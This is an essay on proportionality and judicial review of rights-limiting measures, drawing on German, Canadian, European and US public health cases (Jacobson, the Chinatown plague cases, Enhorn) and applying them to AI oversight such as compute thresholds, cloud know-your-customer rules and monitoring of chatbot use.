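# Proportionality Tests for AI Oversight That Intrudes on Privacy and Liberty

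## Proportionality tests and the AI oversight they would govern

Proportionality is a legal test for deciding when a government may limit a right. A measure passes if it is suitable, necessary and balanced in relation to a legitimate aim. Courts in Germany, Canada and much of Europe apply the test to all kinds of legislation, and public health lawyers have written versions of it for quarantine, compulsory vaccination and disease reporting. Courts in the United States use different standards that partly overlap with it.

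Governments are adopting or considering oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) that would also limit rights. Some measures would track the computing power used for AI models. Others would examine what people ask the models to do, or send inspectors into the companies that build them. Health officials have limited rights in similar ways for well over a century. They have confined people, entered premises and collected private data to stop epidemics, often on poor evidence, and judges have had to decide when they went too far.

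### From Prussian police law to the Canadian Charter

The test began as a check on the police. In its Kreuzberg judgment of 1882, the Prussian Supreme Administrative Court struck down a Berlin police ordinance that restricted building heights to protect the view of a monument. The judges held that the police had power to avert dangers, and that a spoiled view was not a danger. In later cases the court examined whether police measures went further than their aim required. The jurist Fritz Fleiner wrote that the police should not shoot sparrows with cannons, a phrase German lawyers still use to express the idea.

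Judges also found the test useful for detecting bad motives. If an order could not achieve its stated aim, the police had probably wanted something else. The same suspicion arose in the 1958 case that brought proportionality into German constitutional law. Bavaria refused licences for new pharmacies where it thought a town had enough, and the Federal Constitutional Court saw a danger that the rule served to shield existing pharmacists from competition. The court decided the case on the ground that less restrictive rules were available.

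The test spread from Germany to the European Court of Justice. The European Convention on Human Rights contains similar language in Article 8, which protects private life, the home and correspondence but allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society". Canada's 1982 Charter of Rights and Freedoms includes a general clause on limits to rights, which the Supreme Court of Canada turned into a structured test in *R v Oakes* (1986).

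### The four steps

A court first checks the **legal basis and legitimate aim** of a limit on a right. The limit must rest on a law clear enough for people to know what it demands, and the aim must be important enough to justify limiting a right. In Canada, the aim must be "pressing and substantial". According to *Section 1*, the Department of Justice Canada's guide to the Charter clause of that name, judges distrust aims stated in very abstract terms and hold the government to the legislature's purpose when it passed the law. A government therefore cannot justify an old power by giving it a new purpose.

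**Suitability** means that the measure contributes to its stated aim in practice. This requirement is usually easy to meet. In Canada, the government need only show that it is reasonable to suppose the limit may further the goal. David Oakes still won his case at this step. Police had caught him with a small amount of hashish oil, and a statute presumed that anyone who possessed a drug intended to sell it unless they proved otherwise. The court saw no rational connection between possessing a small amount of a drug and trafficking in it.

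**Necessity**, or least restrictive means, requires that no equally effective measure would intrude less on rights. Courts differ on how strictly they read "equally". German judges reject a measure only if a less intrusive alternative would clearly have worked as well. Canadian judges are somewhat less exact and require only that the alternative achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner". They also allow the legislature some room. According to Simon Fraser University's summary of the test, the Supreme Court modified it within months of *Oakes* in *Edwards Books*, where the judges declined to hold the legislature to a standard of perfection.

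In the last step, **balancing**, the court asks whether the benefit of a suitable and necessary measure justifies its burden on rights. The heavier the burden, the more important the aim has to be. Governments rarely lose at this step. The Canadian guide lists only one case, *R v K.R.J.* (2016), in which the Supreme Court found that a measure passed every earlier step and failed on balance alone. Most of the dispute is over necessity, where a government is obviously tempted to define its aim so narrowly that only its own measure could achieve it. Canadian judges guard against this by rejecting any aim that merely describes the chosen means.

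The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions in the Fourth Act* (2021) summarizes a ruling in which German judges applied all these steps to pandemic restrictions. In April 2021 the federal parliament had limited private gatherings to one household plus one other person and imposed a curfew from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. The rules took effect in any district where the seven-day rate of new COVID-19 infections exceeded 100 per 100,000 people for three days running. They lapsed when the rate stayed below 100 for five working days, and the whole scheme expired on 30 June. Protecting life and the hospitals was clearly a legitimate aim. The measures were suitable because expert bodies largely agreed that fewer contacts meant fewer infections. On necessity, the judges accepted parliament's view that vaccination and rules on how people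 behaved when they met would not have worked as well. In the balancing, they gave weight to the regional trigger and the law's short duration, since a loss of freedom is in principle less severe the shorter it lasts.

The ruling also depended on deference, the degree to which a court accepts the government's judgment of facts and risks. The judges said that where an interference is serious, doubts about the facts must not, in principle, all count against the people whose rights are at stake. But because the science was tentative and the interests at risk were so important, they required only that parliament's assessment be "tenable". The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties organisation, objected that the court stressed parliament's latitude at virtually every point, and that a great deal looks justifiable during a pandemic. The objection has force, because the same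 four steps can be a demanding test or a mild one depending on how readily judges accept the government's assessment.

A more general complaint is that courts do not really follow the steps. Paul de Hert (2024), in *Proportionality in modern regulatory states confused about priorities*, argues that European judges like the expert language of proportionality but give themselves leeway in applying it, and that their unstated preferences often favour the state. He also cites the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who accepted balancing where individuals' rights conflict but opposed weighing a person's rights against the demands of society at large. Dworkin thought that a right that gives way whenever the public would benefit is hardly a right, and that governments should override important rights only for reasons such as preventing a catastrophe or averting a clear and substantial risk. A proportionality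 test is unlikely to produce one correct answer about AI oversight, but it can force a government to state its aim and explain why gentler means would fail.

### Standards of review in the United States

The US Bill of Rights has no general clause on limiting rights, and the First Amendment reads as a flat ban on laws that abridge free speech. American courts have therefore had to supply the limits themselves, by sorting cases into tiers.

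Strict scrutiny is the most demanding standard. The government must prove that its law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which usually means that no less restrictive law would serve that interest. Rational-basis review is the least demanding. The challenger must show that the law has no rational connection to any legitimate interest, and nearly always loses. Intermediate scrutiny lies between them and requires the law to be substantially related to an important interest.

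Strict scrutiny resembles the necessity step, but an American judge first decides what kind of right or classification the law affects, and that choice often settles the outcome. A duty on companies to report their computing power would probably count as economic regulation and receive rational-basis review. A rule about what people may ask a chatbot could count as a limit on speech and face strict scrutiny. A German court would apply the same four steps to both. De Hert thinks Europe could learn from the American approach, because European courts are vaguer about matters such as the burden of proof.

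### The public health versions

In 1984 a group of experts in international law met in Siracusa, Sicily, to work out when states may restrict the rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main human rights treaties. The resulting *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions in the International Covenant* (UN Economic and Social Council, 1985) do not bind states, but they give the international test in its most usable form. A restriction must respond to a pressing public or social need, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to it. The state must use no more restrictive means than the purpose requires, and it bears the burden of justification. Public health is a valid ground only for measures aimed specifically at preventing disease or injury or at caring for the sick. The state may not use a restriction for any purpose other than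 the one that justified it. Privacy lawyers call this kind of reuse of data or powers function creep.

Stricter principles apply when a state suspends some rights outright in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state must be facing an "actual, clear, present, or imminent danger"; fear of a potential danger is not enough. The legislature must review the need for the measures promptly and periodically. Many emergency laws go further by including a sunset clause, under which a power expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

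Lawrence Gostin, a professor at Georgetown University, wrote the most systematic version for health officials. In *Public Health Law in a New Century* (2000), he says officials should use scientific evidence to demonstrate a significant risk, then show that the intervention works, that its economic costs and its burdens on individuals are reasonable, and that its benefits and burdens are fairly distributed. The four-step test has no separate steps for cost or fairness. Gostin measures a burden by how deeply it invades a right, how many people it affects and how long it lasts. Isolating one patient is a smaller burden than quarantining a district, and a short isolation for measles is a smaller burden than an indefinite one for HIV.

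Gostin's treatment of risk matters most for AI. The graver the possible harm, the lower the probability that officials need to show, but the risk must always be significant and not "speculative, theoretical, or remote". HIV infection is a terrible harm, for example, but Gostin sees no case for coercing surgeons if the chance that they will infect a patient is negligible.

Gostin (2005), in *Jacobson v Massachusetts at 100 years*, found four standards (necessity, reasonable means, proportionality and harm avoidance) in the Supreme Court's 1905 decision on compulsory smallpox vaccination. Gostin (2018), in *Mandatory vaccination*, discussed Israel's response to poliovirus in its sewage and corrected a common misreading of necessity. He explained that officials must look in good faith for gentler measures that work equally well, but need not choose a less effective measure just because it is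 voluntary.

Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, point out that the necessity condition in an influential framework by James Childress and colleagues cannot settle a choice between a harsh measure that works better and a mild one that works less well, which only balancing can do. They also argue that the condition suits cases with one goal and one intervention. Where several measures together would do more good than the mildest one alone, a rule that permits only the mildest wrongly excludes the combination. Proposals for AI oversight usually combine several measures, so this problem will recur.

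The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, offers a rougher aid called the "intervention ladder". *Return to Status Quo Ante*, an article on reversible pandemic measures, describes the ladder as running from doing nothing or informing people up to restricting their movement. A government should have a reason for each step up.

### A contaminated well and a quarantined town

Suppose thirty people in a town of two thousand get cholera in one week, and nearly all of them drank from the same well. The health officer can close the well or forbid anyone to leave the town.

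Either order needs a statute that gives the officer the power to make it. If the statute covers only water supplies, the quarantine fails without further analysis. Both orders have a legitimate aim, which is to prevent further cases of cholera.

Closing the well is suitable because it cuts people off from the source of the cholera. The quarantine is barely suitable, since it may stop infected people from carrying the disease elsewhere but leaves the whole town drinking the same water. It fails the necessity step because closing the well prevents more cases and only requires the townspeople to walk farther for water.

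The closure must still pass the balancing step. If there is another well ten minutes away, the burden is slight. But if this is the only water for miles, closing the well could do more harm than the cholera, so the officer would have to bring in water by cart before the order could pass.

If the disease is instead pneumonic plague, which spreads from person to person through coughing, closing the well achieves nothing and fails on suitability. The alternative to quarantine is now isolating the sick and their close contacts. If officers can find those people in time, isolation works as well and confines perhaps fifty people instead of two thousand, so the quarantine fails again. If they cannot, the quarantine may be necessary, and a judge must weigh the liberty of a town of mostly healthy people against the infections the quarantine would prevent elsewhere. A ten-day quarantine with food deliveries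 might pass, but an order with no end date probably would not.

In practice the officer may not yet know which disease it is. Weak evidence is enough to justify shutting the well for three days while a laboratory tests the water, because the closure does little harm, but the same evidence would hardly justify sealing the town.

### Compute, model use and developers

Different public health powers affect different rights. In *Law and the Public's Health*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Gostin pairs disease surveillance with privacy, quarantine with liberty, and the inspection of businesses with economic rights. Similarly, the rights that AI oversight affects depend on whether it targets computing power, the use of models or the companies that develop them.

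Compute is the computing power that trains or runs an AI model. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, and a regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge software. A law may set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). It may also impose a know-your-customer rule, which requires cloud companies to verify and record who rents their machines. These measures can intrude on the privacy of cloud customers, including universities, hospitals and small firms with no interest in building a dangerous model. A record of who rented how many chips, and when, can expose a research plan or a business strategy even if nobody reads the data on the machines. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* warns that tracing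 chips to stop smuggling could also make users' devices trackable or open security backdoors.

Monitoring model use includes monitoring what people type into chatbots. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, marriages and politics, often more frankly than they would ask a friend, and a record of those conversations is close to the private correspondence that Article 8 of the European Convention protects. A company or agency that scans every conversation to find a few dangerous ones is doing bulk collection, which means gathering data on whole populations without suspecting any individual. Freedom of expression is also at stake. The Global Network Initiative describes how vague prohibitions have a chilling effect, leading people to stop exercising their rights and companies to censor more than the law requires.

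Oversight of developers applies to companies that train AI models, especially frontier developers, whose models are the most capable under a given law's definition. They may have to register, assess risks, and admit inspectors or auditors. The burden is mainly economic, in the form of cost, delay and the exposure of trade secrets. Gostin's essay notes that courts have long upheld such burdens on business, though inspectors may need a search warrant. The companies' researchers have separate interests, since an inspection can include their messages and unpublished experiments, and a ban on a line of research limits what they may work on. The content of a duty also matters. The Global Network Initiative regards mandatory risk assessments as generally legitimate, but cites China as a place where developers may have to censor lawful expression to satisfy an assessment of "core socialist values".

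### An argument by analogy

Applying public health tests to these measures is only partly an argument by analogy. The German judges reviewed the COVID-19 restrictions under the requirements that govern all legislation interfering with fundamental rights, and they would review a law on data centres under the same requirements. But Gostin and others wrote their criteria for disease, so applying them to AI is an analogy. So is using rulings on quarantine or vaccination, which do not bind judges in AI cases, as guides to cases about chips and chatbots.

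Several writers have made related arguments. In a 2023 commentary for the O'Neill Institute at Georgetown University, James Hodge and other public health lawyers treated AI as a threat to public health and called for legal controls. They cited a statement in which AI executives and others ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The lawyers did not ask which controls would pass a test of necessity.

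The Global Network Initiative comes closest, examining government action on AI infrastructure, development and deployment for legality, legitimacy, and necessity and proportionality. Its test comes from free expression law under the same treaty that the Siracusa Principles interpret, so the two are closely related. For restrictions on expression, it requires a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat. It acknowledges that this connection is harder to establish for infrastructure, where the effects on rights are indirect and diffuse.

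In *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) address the related question of how British security agencies should judge proportionality when they use AI to analyse data they have already collected. They recommend that agencies track the cumulative intrusion of connected systems, since each may look modest alone, and this also applies well to AI oversight. Authors at the European AI Office have written on proportionate evaluations of AI models. One argument in the debate over halting advanced AI development is that necessity alone is enough.

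The comparison is strongest where one person's conduct can endanger many others and officials must act before they know everything. It is weaker on evidence. In 2021 the German parliament could tie its restrictions to a weekly count of infections, and they ended when the count fell. Some AI harms, such as fraud, can also be counted, but the most serious have not happened, and estimates of their probability differ enormously. A judge as deferential as the German court might accept a tenable forecast. A judge who followed Gostin would first want proof of a reasonable probability of harm, and the emergency part of the Siracusa Principles would rule out any suspension of rights based on apprehension alone.

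## Smallpox, plague and COVID-19 in the US courts

The leading American case on public health powers, *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), arose from a five-dollar fine for refusing a smallpox vaccination. Judges have since cited it to support compulsory sterilisation and limits on church attendance, and they still disagree about what it decided.

### A fine in Cambridge

Smallpox broke out in Boston in May 1901. It infected more than 1,500 people and killed almost 300 before the last cases appeared in March 1903. In *The Long Shadow of Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, Farber (2020) describes how doctors offered free vaccination at public stations and workplaces, and later went from door to door. Police forced homeless people to be vaccinated.

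Massachusetts law allowed a city's board of health to require vaccination when the board thought it necessary for public health or safety. On 27 February 1902, the board in Cambridge ordered vaccination for every inhabitant who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897. The city provided the vaccine free, and an adult who refused had to pay $5. The statute let a doctor's certificate excuse a child but made no such exception for adults.

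Henning Jacobson, the pastor of a Swedish Lutheran church, refused vaccination. He said that a childhood vaccination had caused him long and extreme suffering, and that he had seen a similar result in his son. The city prosecuted six people, including Jacobson and the assistant city clerk, and the Massachusetts Anti-Compulsory Vaccination Society chose a lawyer for the two men. At trial Jacobson offered evidence that vaccination quite often caused serious injury and occasionally death, and that these harms were unpredictable. The judge excluded all of it as immaterial, and the jury convicted him.

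Jacobson argued that compulsory vaccination violated the liberty that the Fourteenth Amendment protects against the states. The Supreme Court rejected his claim 7–2. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, Harlan (1905) wrote for the majority that the law fell within the police power, a state's general authority to protect public health and safety. He compared vaccination with military conscription, and with holding a healthy traveller on a ship where others had caught yellow fever. He reasoned that a community has a right to defend itself against an epidemic, and that one person who enjoys the community's protection cannot veto the measures it takes.

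Harlan also approved the exclusion of Jacobson's evidence. Some doctors doubted vaccination, but he assumed that the legislature had known of their views and had chosen between the two theories, and he saw no reason for a jury to choose again. He quoted a New York ruling that a legislature may act on the common belief of the public and most doctors, even if science might one day prove them wrong. His notes, which FindLaw reprints with the opinion, list countries that had made vaccination compulsory, beginning with Bavaria in 1807. The deference in *Jacobson* therefore had considerable evidence behind it. Doctors had used the vaccine for a century and smallpox was already spreading in Cambridge, so Harlan did not have to consider how far a legislature may go on the basis of a forecast.

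Harlan did set limits. Judges should strike down a health law that has "no real or substantial relation" to its aim, or that is "beyond all question, a plain, palpable invasion" of constitutional rights. They may also step in if officials treat particular people arbitrarily, or go far beyond what public safety reasonably requires. Finally, he said that courts could protect an adult whose health would make vaccination "cruel and inhuman in the last degree". That last exception did not help Jacobson, who had offered to prove that vaccination harmed him as a child but not that he was medically unfit in 1902.

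Gostin drew his four standards from this opinion, but they are tidier than the original. Farber notes that Harlan worded the test in several ways. A judge who starts from "beyond all question" will uphold almost any measure, while one who starts from what safety reasonably requires will ask whether a gentler measure would have worked. The penalty was mild. The statute did not authorise anyone to vaccinate Jacobson by force, and Farber thinks the order had probably expired before the Supreme Court ruled, so Jacobson probably never had to have the vaccine.

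### Plague in San Francisco

Five years earlier, a federal judge in California had struck down two measures against bubonic plague. On 18 May 1900, San Francisco's board of health declared that the disease was present in the city. The next day, according to The Washington Times (2014), inoculators entered Chinatown with an experimental vaccine, the Haffkine prophylactic, which few residents accepted. Officials then refused to let Chinese residents leave the city without a certificate of inoculation. Wong Wai, a resident, sued on behalf of about 25,000 Chinese people in a city of 350,000.

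Morrow (1900), in *Wong Wai v. Williamson*, found very little to support the rule. The city's legislature had not authorised it. Counsel for the officials suggested that Asians were more liable to plague, but offered no evidence. Nobody had declared any house or block infected, and Chinese residents could still move freely within the city.

The most damaging evidence was the federal government's own medical instructions. The Surgeon General of the Marine Hospital Service had advised that the Haffkine vaccine was for people about to enter an infected place and could kill someone who already carried the infection, but the officials were requiring it of people leaving one. Morrow granted an injunction, and two other judges who had heard the case agreed.

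The board then imposed a quarantine, ordering the health officer on 29 May to close off twelve blocks of Chinatown "until further notice" and citing nine deaths from plague. Jew Ho, who ran a grocery store on Stockton Street, sued because the order kept his customers away. The board replied that it had exclusive authority over such matters and that the court could not question whether its measures were reasonable.

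Morrow (1900), in *Jew Ho v. Williamson et al*, answered by quoting an 1887 Supreme Court decision on Kansas's alcohol ban. That decision required judges to look at the substance of a health law and ask whether it had a "real or substantial relation" to its purpose. Harlan took his test in *Jacobson* from the same decision, so the courts used the same wording to uphold the vaccination order and strike down the quarantine.

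The quarantine failed on suitability. Morrow explained that health officers normally isolate the infected house, ship or railway carriage first, to confine the disease to as few people as possible. Here they shut in some 10,000 people and let them mix freely, although the officials claimed deaths in only seven or eight of the twelve blocks. Morrow concluded that if plague was present, this kind of quarantine would help spread it.

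Neither side understood the disease well. A physician who gave evidence for Jew Ho thought that the nine people could not have died of plague, because hundreds of cases would have followed. He was wrong, but Morrow's reasoning did not depend on that evidence. Morrow assumed that the disease passed mainly from person to person, whereas bubonic plague usually spreads through the fleas of infected rats. His conclusion still holds, because a police line around twelve blocks does not stop rats.

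The quarantine also failed because officials applied it unequally. The order covered everyone in the district, but officials ran the line behind certain buildings to leave out residents who were not Chinese. They explained that Chinese residents might infect one another. Morrow rejected this explanation and described the law as enforced "with an evil eye and an unequal hand", a phrase from an earlier case about San Francisco's Chinese laundries. The poor fit between the line and actual exposure to plague was itself a sign that officials had drawn it by race.

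Morrow also noticed that the board could not say whether Jew Ho had ever been exposed to plague. He did not blame its lawyers, because officials who confine ten thousand people at once will know nothing about most of them. Bulk data collection has the same weakness.

### From vaccination to sterilisation

In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman the state had classed as mentally unfit. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". In *Jacobson 2.0*, Steiner-Dillon and Ryan (2021) point out that *Jacobson* was the only case he cited for that principle. They argue that *Jacobson*'s open-ended deference leaves health powers open to "egregious abuse".

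That is fair, but Holmes also had to ignore most of what Harlan wrote. Virginia faced no epidemic, and it proposed to sterilize Buck permanently, whereas Massachusetts had only fined Jacobson. Holmes kept the general idea that individuals must sometimes give way to the common good, but dropped the facts that had made it acceptable in Cambridge. A government arguing from vaccination to AI could make the same mistake if it cites *Jacobson* only for the idea that safety outweighs liberty.

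### Worship during COVID-19

In the spring of 2020 many American judges turned to *Jacobson* for a rule on emergency measures. Texas had ordered doctors to postpone non-urgent procedures, and its attorney general read the order as covering nearly all abortions. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the state enforce the order in *In re Abbott*. The majority set aside the usual test for abortion laws and held that, during a public health crisis, judges could strike down a measure only if it failed Harlan's most deferential formulation. They suggested that the same applied to worship, assembly and travel. Dozens of courts took this approach within months, while others kept applying the ordinary standards of review.

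The Supreme Court first considered limits on worship in *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*, in May 2020. California had restricted services to 25% of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower, and a church asked for an immediate injunction. The Court refused, 5–4. Chief Justice John Roberts, concurring, observed that California applied similar or stricter limits to concerts, lectures, films and sporting events, where people also sit close together for long periods, and looser limits to shops and banks, where they do not. Citing *Jacobson*, he wrote that the Constitution leaves public health mainly to politically accountable officials, who need broad latitude when the science is uncertain.

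Lower courts relied heavily on this concurrence, probably too heavily. Roberts was deciding whether to grant an emergency injunction, which required the church to show that its rights were "indisputably clear". He also thought that California's restrictions would satisfy ordinary First Amendment law, so he did not need a special rule for pandemics.

Six months later, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the Court reached the opposite result and blocked New York's limits on attendance at religious services by five votes to four. Amy Coney Barrett had by then replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The state had capped attendance at 10 people in its "red" zones, where infection was worst, and at 25 in "orange" zones. Many businesses in the red zones had no cap.

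The majority applied strict scrutiny because it found that New York had singled out houses of worship for especially harsh treatment. Stopping COVID-19 was plainly a compelling interest, but the rules were not narrowly tailored to it. The state had no evidence that the churches and synagogues in the case had spread the disease. Nearly all the affected churches could seat at least 500 people, and the state could have tied attendance to the size of the building.

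Roberts dissented, mainly because the governor had already moved the churches out of the strictest zones and an injunction would have changed nothing. He did say that limits of 10 and 25 people seemed "unduly restrictive". His two opinions are consistent, since in a church with a thousand seats, a limit of a quarter of capacity is much lighter than a limit of ten people.

The justices' conclusions depended largely on which activities they compared with worship. Roberts had compared it with concerts and lectures. The majority in the New York case chose shops, acupuncture clinics and campsites, and the dissenters replied that New York treated concerts and lectures at least as strictly as religious services. The dissenters had the better comparison, because an hour of singing in a closed room carries more risk than a visit to a shop, but this does not show that the cap of ten was necessary.

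In *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021) the Court made the rule more demanding. California had limited gatherings in private homes, including prayer meetings, to three households. The majority held that a law must pass strict scrutiny whenever it treats any comparable secular activity more favourably than religious exercise. Whether two activities are comparable depends on the risks they pose, and the government must show that less restrictive precautions would not be enough.

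Justice Neil Gorsuch used the New York case to attack the prevailing reading of *Jacobson*, in a concurrence that no other justice joined. He argued that Harlan, though writing before the tiers of scrutiny existed, had essentially applied rational-basis review, the ordinary test for the kind of right that Jacobson claimed. He also considered the burden avoidable, because Jacobson could take the vaccine, pay the fine or show that he qualified for an exemption. (The statute exempted only children, and Harlan had only left open the possibility of exemptions for adults.) Gorsuch saw nothing in *Jacobson* to justify suspending the normal protection of religion, and he accused Roberts of having encouraged the mistaken reading. Roberts replied that his actual proposition "should be uncontroversial" and that Gorsuch had to reach beyond the words to find a target.

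### Vaccine mandates since the pandemic

Employers' vaccine mandates brought compulsory vaccination, the subject of Jacobson, back to the courts. In August 2021 the Los Angeles school district ordered all its employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19 by mid-October, with medical and religious exemptions. The penalty was much heavier than Jacobson's fine. The district dismissed more than 500 people, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), which supported the challengers.

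The employees argued that *Jacobson* did not apply. They alleged that the COVID-19 vaccines reduced symptoms without preventing infection or transmission, and so were medical treatment for the recipient's benefit. In 2024 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed this argument to proceed. In *The Ninth Circuit's Nod to Anti-Vaccine Advocates*, Hughes and Reiss (2025) criticised the panel for disregarding scientific expertise and for failing to distinguish vaccination from forced treatment.

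A larger panel of eleven judges reversed the result in July 2025. Bennett (2025), in *Health Freedom Defense Fund, Inc. v. Carvalho*, wrote for eight of them that *Jacobson* required rational-basis review, as every federal appeals court to consider the question had held. The district needed only a reasonable belief that vaccination would protect health and safety. Bennett called scientific uncertainty about a vaccine's efficacy "irrelevant". He accepted for the sake of argument that the vaccines only lessened symptoms, and held that even this would suffice.

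Judge Kenneth Lee, joined by one colleague, thought this came "perilously close" to giving the government carte blanche. He read *Jacobson* as a case about contagion and listed Harlan's references to the spread of smallpox. If milder symptoms are enough, he asked, what would stop a government from ordering COVID-19 patients to take ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, because officials believed it helped? Lee conceded that the employees might be wrong about the vaccine, but wanted them to have a chance to present evidence.

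Lee has the better argument in principle. Harlan justified compulsion by the danger that one person's refusal posed to others, and a treatment that helps only the patient does not fit that reasoning. Bennett answered that Jacobson, too, had denied that his vaccine stopped the spread of disease, and had lost without a hearing. That is a strong argument about precedent, but it allows a government to win without showing that its measure protects anyone except the person compelled.

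The employees' lawyers, Street and Howard (2025), asked the Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to consider overruling *Jacobson* or limiting it to its facts. The justices declined to hear the case on 18 May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Justices Deny Review of Los Angeles Schools' Vaccine Mandate*, 2026). Two months earlier they had turned away police officers who wanted them to limit or overturn *Jacobson* in favour of the tiers of scrutiny (Mealey's, *High Court Denies Police Officers' Petition To Review COVID Shot Data Suit*, 2026). On 1 June they refused to hear a challenge by health workers in Washington State (Hoff, *High Court Turns Away Health Workers' Vaccine Mandate Case*, 2026). Such refusals do not endorse the lower courts' rulings, but they leave *Jacobson* in force.

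In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a federal rule that would have required about 84 million employees of larger firms to be vaccinated or tested weekly. The majority ruled without weighing health against liberty. It held that Congress had given the workplace safety agency power over occupational dangers, not over a hazard that people face everywhere. On the same day the Court upheld a vaccination mandate for staff at health facilities that receive federal funds, because a different statute authorized it.

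### One standard or two

The disagreement over *Jacobson* is really about whether an emergency should change the legal test or only the way judges apply it.

Strict scrutiny requires proof that gentler measures would fail, which nobody can provide in the first weeks or months of an epidemic. The case for a separate test begins with this lack of evidence. A court that insists on proof may block a measure that would have saved thousands of lives, but pretending to have seen proof weakens strict scrutiny for ordinary times as well. It may be more honest to admit that a crisis calls for a different rule. Steiner-Dillon and Ryan defend a moderate version, in which states could take temporary measures that might fail ordinary review, but judges would still look for pretext and disproportionate harm.

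History supports the case for ordinary review. Two months after *Jacobson*, the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that limited bakers to sixty hours of work a week. Harlan dissented, applying the same test he had just used for smallpox, so Farber argues that he evidently did not see it as a special rule for epidemics. Farber wants judges to treat epidemic cases like free speech cases involving national security, where they apply the normal test but give substantial weight to the responsible officials' judgment.

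Experience in the pandemic also favours applying the ordinary standards. Courts that did so still upheld most COVID-19 measures, because the public interest was so strong and judges did not expect perfect evidence. Officials had to explain how each restriction served its purpose, and the resulting decisions gave later governments firmer precedents than a blanket rule of deference could have. The pandemic also lasted for years, and judges have no obvious point at which to stop using a test designed for a short crisis.

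Ordinary review seems better than a separate emergency standard, especially for dangers with no natural end, because a separate standard would reward a government for declaring an emergency and prolonging it. But the choice matters less than it may appear. In the vaccination cases, both approaches lead to something like rational-basis review. In other cases, a judge who applies the normal test can still defer as heavily as the German court did over the curfew.

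### Rules from the cases

Some of the following rules are binding law only for particular rights, but together they give a workable set of questions for AI oversight.

- Officials need legal authority for the specific measure. San Francisco's board of health lacked it for compulsory inoculation, and so did the federal workplace agency in 2022, however serious the danger.
- The measure must address the danger by some mechanism that officials can explain, and must not make it worse. Judges should read the government's own technical advice, which defeated the inoculation rule in *Wong Wai*.
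- Restrictions should follow exposure or risk, in enforcement as well as on paper. Activities with similar risks should face similar limits, and the government should have to defend its choice of comparison.
- A legislature may choose between competing expert views when the burden is modest and one view has long experience behind it. Judges should ask for more evidence as the burden grows. The Ninth Circuit did not do so when the penalty rose from $5 to the loss of a job, which is the weakest part of its decision.
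- People for whom a general rule would be unusually harmful need a way to claim an exemption.
- A ruling that upholds a mild measure does not justify a severe one. *Buck v. Bell* is the reason to insist on this.

None of these rules determines how long a restriction may last. Jacobson paid a single fine, and Judge Morrow ended the Chinatown quarantine after only weeks.

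## Detaining people with infectious disease

Detention takes away nearly all of a person's liberty, so judges require stronger justification for it than for a fine or a vaccination. The main modern rulings concern an HIV carrier in Sweden and several tuberculosis patients in the United States. In these cases the state was dealing with a specific person and had some evidence of how that person behaved, so judges could fairly easily ask whether a less restrictive measure would have worked.

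### Seven years of orders in Sweden

In 1994 Eie Enhorn learned that he had HIV and had already infected a young man. That September a county medical officer gave him instructions under Sweden's Infectious Diseases Act. He had to tell sexual partners about his infection, use a condom, and avoid drinking enough to impair his judgment. He also had to inform medical staff before any examination or operation, and keep his appointments.

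Enhorn kept four appointments that autumn and missed five. In February 1995 the medical officer asked a court to isolate him, arguing that he was likely to have sex without thinking of the consequences and that he refused to see a psychiatrist. The court ordered up to three months in hospital, and judges then extended the order by six months at a time. Enhorn kept running away, once for two years. In December 2001 a court refused an extension because nobody knew where he was or how he was behaving. The orders had covered almost seven years, of which he had spent almost a year and a half in hospital.

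In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights set two conditions for detaining someone to stop an infection. The disease must be dangerous to public health or safety, and detention must be the last resort, meaning that officials have considered less severe measures and found them insufficient. Once either condition is no longer met, the state must release the person. HIV clearly met the first condition, but the judges ruled unanimously that Sweden had failed the second.

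The government could not name any less severe measure it had considered between the first order and the last. The medical officer had told the court that Enhorn needed a psychiatrist, but had never included psychiatric treatment in the instructions. No one had instructed him to stop drinking or get treatment for it, either. There was no sign that he had infected anyone, or had sex at all, while at large. The judges also found that such long orders did not strike a fair balance between public health and his liberty.

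The evidence from Enhorn's time at large is weaker than it looks, since a fugitive has good reason to avoid people. He lived for long periods at a farm hostel under a false name, and a Swedish court attributed his seclusion to fear of discovery. Still, a psychiatrist who examined him in 1999 thought that his conduct at liberty was the best guide to whether he would infect others, though any prediction would be a guess. The authorities needed a reason to keep trusting their 1995 prediction over his conduct since then.

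Two judges agreed with the result but criticised the reasoning. Jean-Paul Costa complained that the court had not named the less severe measures, and suggested it should have pointed to the original instructions. He also wondered why, if Enhorn was so dangerous, the authorities had apparently made no great effort to find him. Ireneu Cabral Barreto would have left out the balancing, because he thought it might give governments latitude over personal liberty that the court had always denied them.

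Enhorn's case also shows that regular review can achieve little. Swedish judges reviewed his detention every six months and kept extending it. In 1999 a Swedish parliamentary committee proposed a stricter safeguard, under which any compulsory isolation would end permanently after three months.

### Tuberculosis patients in the US courts

Tuberculosis spreads through the air from people with active disease in their lungs. Drugs usually make a patient non-infectious within days or weeks, but a cure takes six months or more. A patient who stops treatment early may relapse with a drug-resistant strain, so health officials have a reason to keep control of people who are no longer contagious.

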